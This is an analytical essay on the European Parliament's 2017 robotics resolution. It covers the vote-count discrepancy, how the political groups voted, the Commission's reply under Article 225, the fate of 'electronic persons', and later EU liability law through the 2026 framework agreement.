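Parliament adopted the whole resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Agence Europe's report from the time, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, gives the same figures. But Parliament's database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats this.

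The higher figure belongs to another vote. Shortly before the final one, members voted on whether to keep the word "strictly" in recital AD, JURI's summary of the existing liability rules. The result was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and all three numbers match those in the database. The totals differ because 609 members took part in that vote and 604 in the vote on the resolution. The lists of names under the final vote confirm its result as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Somebody probably copied the wrong line of the results table, where the two votes are only two rows apart, but the records do not explain the error.

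Five members later corrected their votes or stated how they had meant to vote. María Teresa Giménez Barbat and Frédérique Ries declared themselves in favour, and Angelika Mlinar, Konstantinos Papadakis and Sotirios Zarianopoulos against. Such corrections appear in the minutes but do not change the result. Counting them would have made it 398 to 125, with 82 abstentions, still far short of 451.

The difference matters because the request needed 376 votes. It passed by 20, whereas 451 votes would have given it a margin of 75. If 21 supporters had abstained, the request would have failed with 375 votes in favour and only 123 against.

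### How the groups voted

The lists of names in the minutes give this breakdown of the final vote:

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 165 | 4 | 11 |
| S&D | 158 | 1 | 0 |
| ECR | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| ALDE | 10 | 43 | 6 |
| GUE/NGL | 7 | 23 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| EFDD | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| ENF | 4 | 29 | 1 |
| Non-attached | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The two largest groups cast 323 votes in favour, 53 short of the 376 needed. The Greens brought the total to 358. The remaining 18 votes had to come from the Eurosceptic EFDD or from groups that mostly opposed the resolution. Thirteen of the EFDD's 14 votes in favour came from its Italian members, including Tamburrano and the shadow rapporteur, Laura Ferrara.

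ALDE's vote is the most surprising, given Selimovic's speech. Selimovic himself voted against the resolution, as did Charanzová and the group's shadow rapporteur, Jean-Marie Cavada. The liberals had helped to remove the robot tax, the basic income and collective claims, but the agency and the electronic person remained in the text, and Charanzová had spoken against both. Most ECR members abstained, including Dzhambazki. Petir, Gericke, Bové and Lebreton, who had all attacked the electronic person, voted against the resolution.

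GUE/NGL probably opposed the resolution for different reasons. Pimenta Lopes, who abstained, had complained that there was too little in the report about insecure work and unemployment, and the plenary had just removed two of its main passages on the social effects of robots.

### What the plenary left unchanged

The resolution is otherwise very close to the committee report. The plenary kept the electronic-person option word for word. It also kept the compulsory insurance, the compensation fund, the register, the possible agency and the open choice between strict liability and risk management.

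Most of the remaining differences are language corrections, though the sentence in paragraph 59(b) is still unfinished. Somebody also updated the text after the vote. Paragraph 35 cites the EU's medical devices regulation by its number, 2017/745, which the EU did not adopt until April 2017.

### Reactions on the day

Delvaux had won the vote but was unhappy with the result. In a statement quoted by EU Reporter, she first said she was pleased, but then qualified this. According to Agence Europe, she wrote on Twitter that she was "disappointed because of the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". Her complaint is fair for paragraph 44, where the EPP and ALDE had requested the split vote that removed the debate on basic income. It fits the resolution as a whole less well, since more votes for the resolution came from the EPP than from any other group, including her own.

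In the debate, her opponents had explained why they wanted to remove the economic passages. Kallas and Boni argued that a tax would discourage innovation or come too early, and Pospíšil wanted the report to keep to civil law. On the day of the vote, the EPP Group's *AI* (2017) presented the resolution as a way to boost innovation, settle liability and set ethical standards. The Greens/EFA group also welcomed action on liability, but called the report "very cautious" about jobs and social security.

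## What the resolution obliged the Commission to do

The resolution required the Commission either to follow Parliament's recommendations or to state its reasons for refusing, as EU Reporter noted on the day of the vote. It placed no new duty on anyone else and changed no law, so courts still had to apply the existing liability rules and robots gained no legal status.

### Two different requests

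The Commission's duty under Article 225 arose from paragraph 65, where Parliament asked for a directive on civil law rules on robotics that followed the recommendations in the annex. In paragraph 51, Parliament described the same law more loosely, as one that would deal with legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years and be accompanied by guidelines and codes of conduct.

Electronic persons appeared only in paragraph 59, where the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions when it carried out an impact assessment, the study in which the Commission compares options before it proposes a law. The Commission would have no impact assessment in which to study the idea unless it prepared a law. Even then, it could do everything Parliament had asked by studying electronic persons, rejecting them, and proposing a directive with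 compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Later accounts often blur this difference. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a paper on legal personhood for AI, calls paragraph 59(f) a "recommendation" to the Commission. This overstates the text, because Parliament recommended only a study.

Even the main request gave the Commission a lot of discretion, because paragraph 53 made the choice between strict liability and risk management depend on the Commission's own evaluation.

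### The time limits

Article 225 sets no deadline. The deadlines come from agreements between the institutions. *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021) describes these agreements in a study of how such requests work. Under point 16 of the 2010 framework agreement between Parliament and the Commission, the Commission must reply within three months. It must then present a proposal within a year of the request or include one in its work programme for the following year. If it decides against a proposal, it must give Parliament detailed reasons. Point 10 of the 2016 agreement on better law-making, which the Council also signed, adds that the Commission should analyse possible alternatives where appropriate and respond to any concerns about the benefits of EU action and the cost of doing without it.

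For the robotics resolution, the three months ended on 16 May 2017 and the year on 16 February 2018.

Article 295 TFEU allows the institutions to make such agreements binding, but they cannot override the Treaties, which leave the decision to propose a law with the Commission. The agreements therefore bind the Commission to answer and explain. The one-year limit matters only if the Commission has decided to act, even though the wording on deadlines reads like a commitment. The agreements contain no penalty for missing a deadline.

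According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2013), many people argue that Parliament could sue the Commission if it refused to propose a law without explaining why. Parliament would be much less likely to succeed in forcing the Commission to propose one. In case C-418/18 P, on a European citizens' initiative, the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to make the proposal the citizens wanted. It also held that judges should check such political choices only for manifest errors. Ridley notes that others have compared citizens' initiatives with Article 225 requests, so the Court would probably treat Parliament similarly.

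### The Commissioner's statement

Members had some idea of the Commission's response before they voted. Carlos Moedas, the Commissioner for research, spoke in the debate of 15 February on behalf of his colleague Věra Jourová. He praised the report and agreed that Europe needed a coherent approach, but did not promise a directive.

He mainly argued that robots were already subject to the law. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, he listed the EU's rules on machinery, product safety and data protection, and pending legislation on medical devices and drones. He accepted that digital technologies made it hard to determine who was liable when something failed. In January, the Commission had begun a consultation that covered liability for autonomous systems, and it was also evaluating the Product Liability Directive. He wanted more testing first, including cross-border routes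 for connected automated cars, because the results would help in designing suitable rules.

He concluded that Parliament's ideas needed "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could decide whether new laws were necessary. He did not mention electronic persons, which several members criticised in the same debate. His position was close to the wording of paragraph 53, so members who had softened the strict liability rule in committee had also made it easier for the Commission to wait.

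### The formal reply

Parltrack lists the Commission's formal response as SP(2017)310. The National Law Review reports that the Commission published a paper in response to the resolution on 16 May 2017, and this is almost certainly the same document. If so, the Commission answered on the last day allowed.

The National Law Review describes Commission initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. The Commission thus took up several of Parliament's subjects, but by working on existing laws and particular sectors. The initiatives included neither a legal status for electronic persons nor the general directive on robotics that Parliament had requested.

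The reply met the three-month limit. Whether the Commission fully met its duty to give reasons is less clear, because it had postponed the decision instead of refusing, and Article 225 does not cover postponement. The one-year limit was meant to prevent requests from being delayed indefinitely, but the Commission had not proposed the directive by 16 February 2018 and never did. The best defence of its conduct is that it had explained why it was waiting and was carrying out the evaluation it had promised. That satisfies the Treaty reasonably well, since the Commission did give reasons for not yet proposing a law. It fits the 2010 agreement less well, because after a year Parliament should have had either a planned proposal or a detailed explanation of why there would be none.

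### The Commission and its experts turn away from personhood

In 2018 a group of 285 politicians, researchers and other experts signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea of electronic persons. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, they drew on a report by a UNESCO ethics commission, which had found it "highly counter-intuitive" to call machines persons when they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. This is a weak argument against a purely legal status, since companies are legal persons and have no self-awareness either. But the letter showed how little support the idea had among people working on robots.

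The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. In it, the Commission promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on possible gaps in the liability rules, both by mid-2019, but no new liability law. *The timeline of e-personhood*, a 2019 Maastricht University post, described the strategy as a "blocking wall", at least for now, to further discussion of electronic personhood at EU level.

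A group of experts gave the clearest answer to paragraph 59(f). The Commission had asked them to examine whether existing liability rules suited new technologies. In their November 2019 report, they concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary because the law could attribute any harm to existing people or organisations. They also pointed out that an electronic person would need assets to pay victims, which would in effect cap liability at the value of those assets. Victims would then seek compensation from the people behind the machine, as creditors sometimes do with companies. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* said the Commission might "turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's idea.

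The experts thought the existing rules were inadequate. They recommended strict liability for people who operate especially risky technology in public spaces, easier rules of proof for victims, and compulsory insurance in some situations. They rejected the idea of an electronic person but supported several of the other ideas on Parliament's list.

### Parliament asks again

On 20 October 2020 a newly elected Parliament made a second request under Article 225, this time on civil liability for AI. JURI was again responsible, with Axel Voss, a German EPP member, as rapporteur. The request passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, a much wider margin than in 2017.

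It was also far more precise. Parliament attached a complete draft regulation, under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. Members also stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, less than four years after Parliament had asked the Commission to study electronic persons.

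The Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with two proposals. One was an AI Liability Directive for cases in which the victim had to prove fault. It would allow courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In its impact assessment, the Commission compared these measures with a stronger option that added strict liability and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. It chose the milder measures and a later review. Electronic persons were not among the main options, although the 2017 resolution had asked the Commission to consider them in this type of study.

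The AI Liability Directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs claims that depend on fault.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The second proposal of 2022 became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products put on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products.

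The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether or not it is part of a physical machine. This makes it broader than the 2017 resolution, which required a smart robot to have some physical form. The directive also addresses the problem that had led JURI to begin with liability. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that designs a machine capable of unexpected behaviour can therefore remain liable for the resulting harm.

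Suppose a household robot learns a new way of moving furniture and injures a visitor. The visitor has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But if the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the visitor shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

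This comes close to one recommendation in the 2017 annex, that accident investigators should have access to source code, input data and construction details when they need them. But the new directive still requires a defect, whereas Parliament had described strict liability as requiring proof only of damage and a causal link. The directive also does not make insurance compulsory or create a compensation fund for robots, the two measures the annex had recommended most firmly.

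The Commission was already evaluating the old rules when Parliament voted, as Moedas had told members, so the directive cannot be credited entirely to the 2017 resolution. The resolution probably added political pressure to work that was under way.

### How much such a request can achieve

There is good evidence that Article 225 requests are weak. Ridley cites a study of specific requests for legislation that Parliament made between January 2017 and May 2019, in ordinary own-initiative reports and legislative-initiative reports. The Commission replied to 66 per cent of them and met the three-month limit in only 11 per cent. It did what it had promised in 56 per cent. By that standard, the Commission answered the robotics resolution unusually promptly, within three months.

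Ridley also reports that researchers have found no clear evidence that the Commission takes legislative-initiative reports more seriously than ordinary ones. If that is right, Delvaux's supporters may have gained little from winning 376 votes instead of a simple majority. Members were already unhappy with the Commission's record. On 16 February 2017, the day of the robotics vote, Parliament also adopted two of the resolutions that Ridley cites as demanding better treatment of its requests or a direct right to propose laws.

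The argument that Parliament's requests set the agenda rests on their longer-term effects. Maurer and Wolf (2020), in a study that Parliament commissioned, describe own-initiative reports as widely underestimated. Ridley adds that the Commission's response may be the wrong measure of success, since Parliament's request for a right to disconnect from work inspired some member states to legislate. The robotics file supports a modest version of this view. The 2017 resolution made liability for autonomous machines a public question, and Parliament later made a better request on the subject, which led to a proposal. But the members who voted in 2017 could not control which of their ideas the Commission would pursue, and the idea that attracted the most attention was dropped.

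The Commission's political commitments also changed between the two requests. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission President, promised to answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act, within the limits of the EU's principles on law-making. In a debate on 8 June 2022, one speaker said that the Commission had kept this promise with only one or two exceptions (European Parliament, 2022). The next day Parliament adopted a resolution calling for a direct right to propose laws, by 420 votes to 117, with 35 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, gives as one reason the lack of an appropriate response to most of its requests. That complaint covered a longer period than the promise, which makes the two views easier to reconcile. Parliament's summary of the resolution says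 that most requests since 2011 had received no appropriate proposal until 2019.

The Commission could still delay, as the right to disconnect shows. To reach the necessary majority, supporters of that right had accepted an amendment about giving employers and unions time to carry out their own agreement. According to Ridley, the Commission replied on time but relied on that amendment, and had proposed nothing by the end of 2021. The robotics resolution had a similar weakness, since Parliament had asked in the same text for a law and for an evaluation to be done first.

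Parliament and the Commission have since replaced the 2010 agreement. Members approved the new one in March 2026 by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions (European Parliament, *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*), and the two presidents signed it on 28 April (European Commission, *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership*, 2026). The new text, set out in the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), keeps the limits of three months and one year. Committees must now invite the Commission to discuss a draft request, and Parliament may ask it to explain its plans in plenary afterwards. The Commission can still refuse a request if it gives detailed reasons, and the agreement expressly leaves both institutions' powers unchanged.
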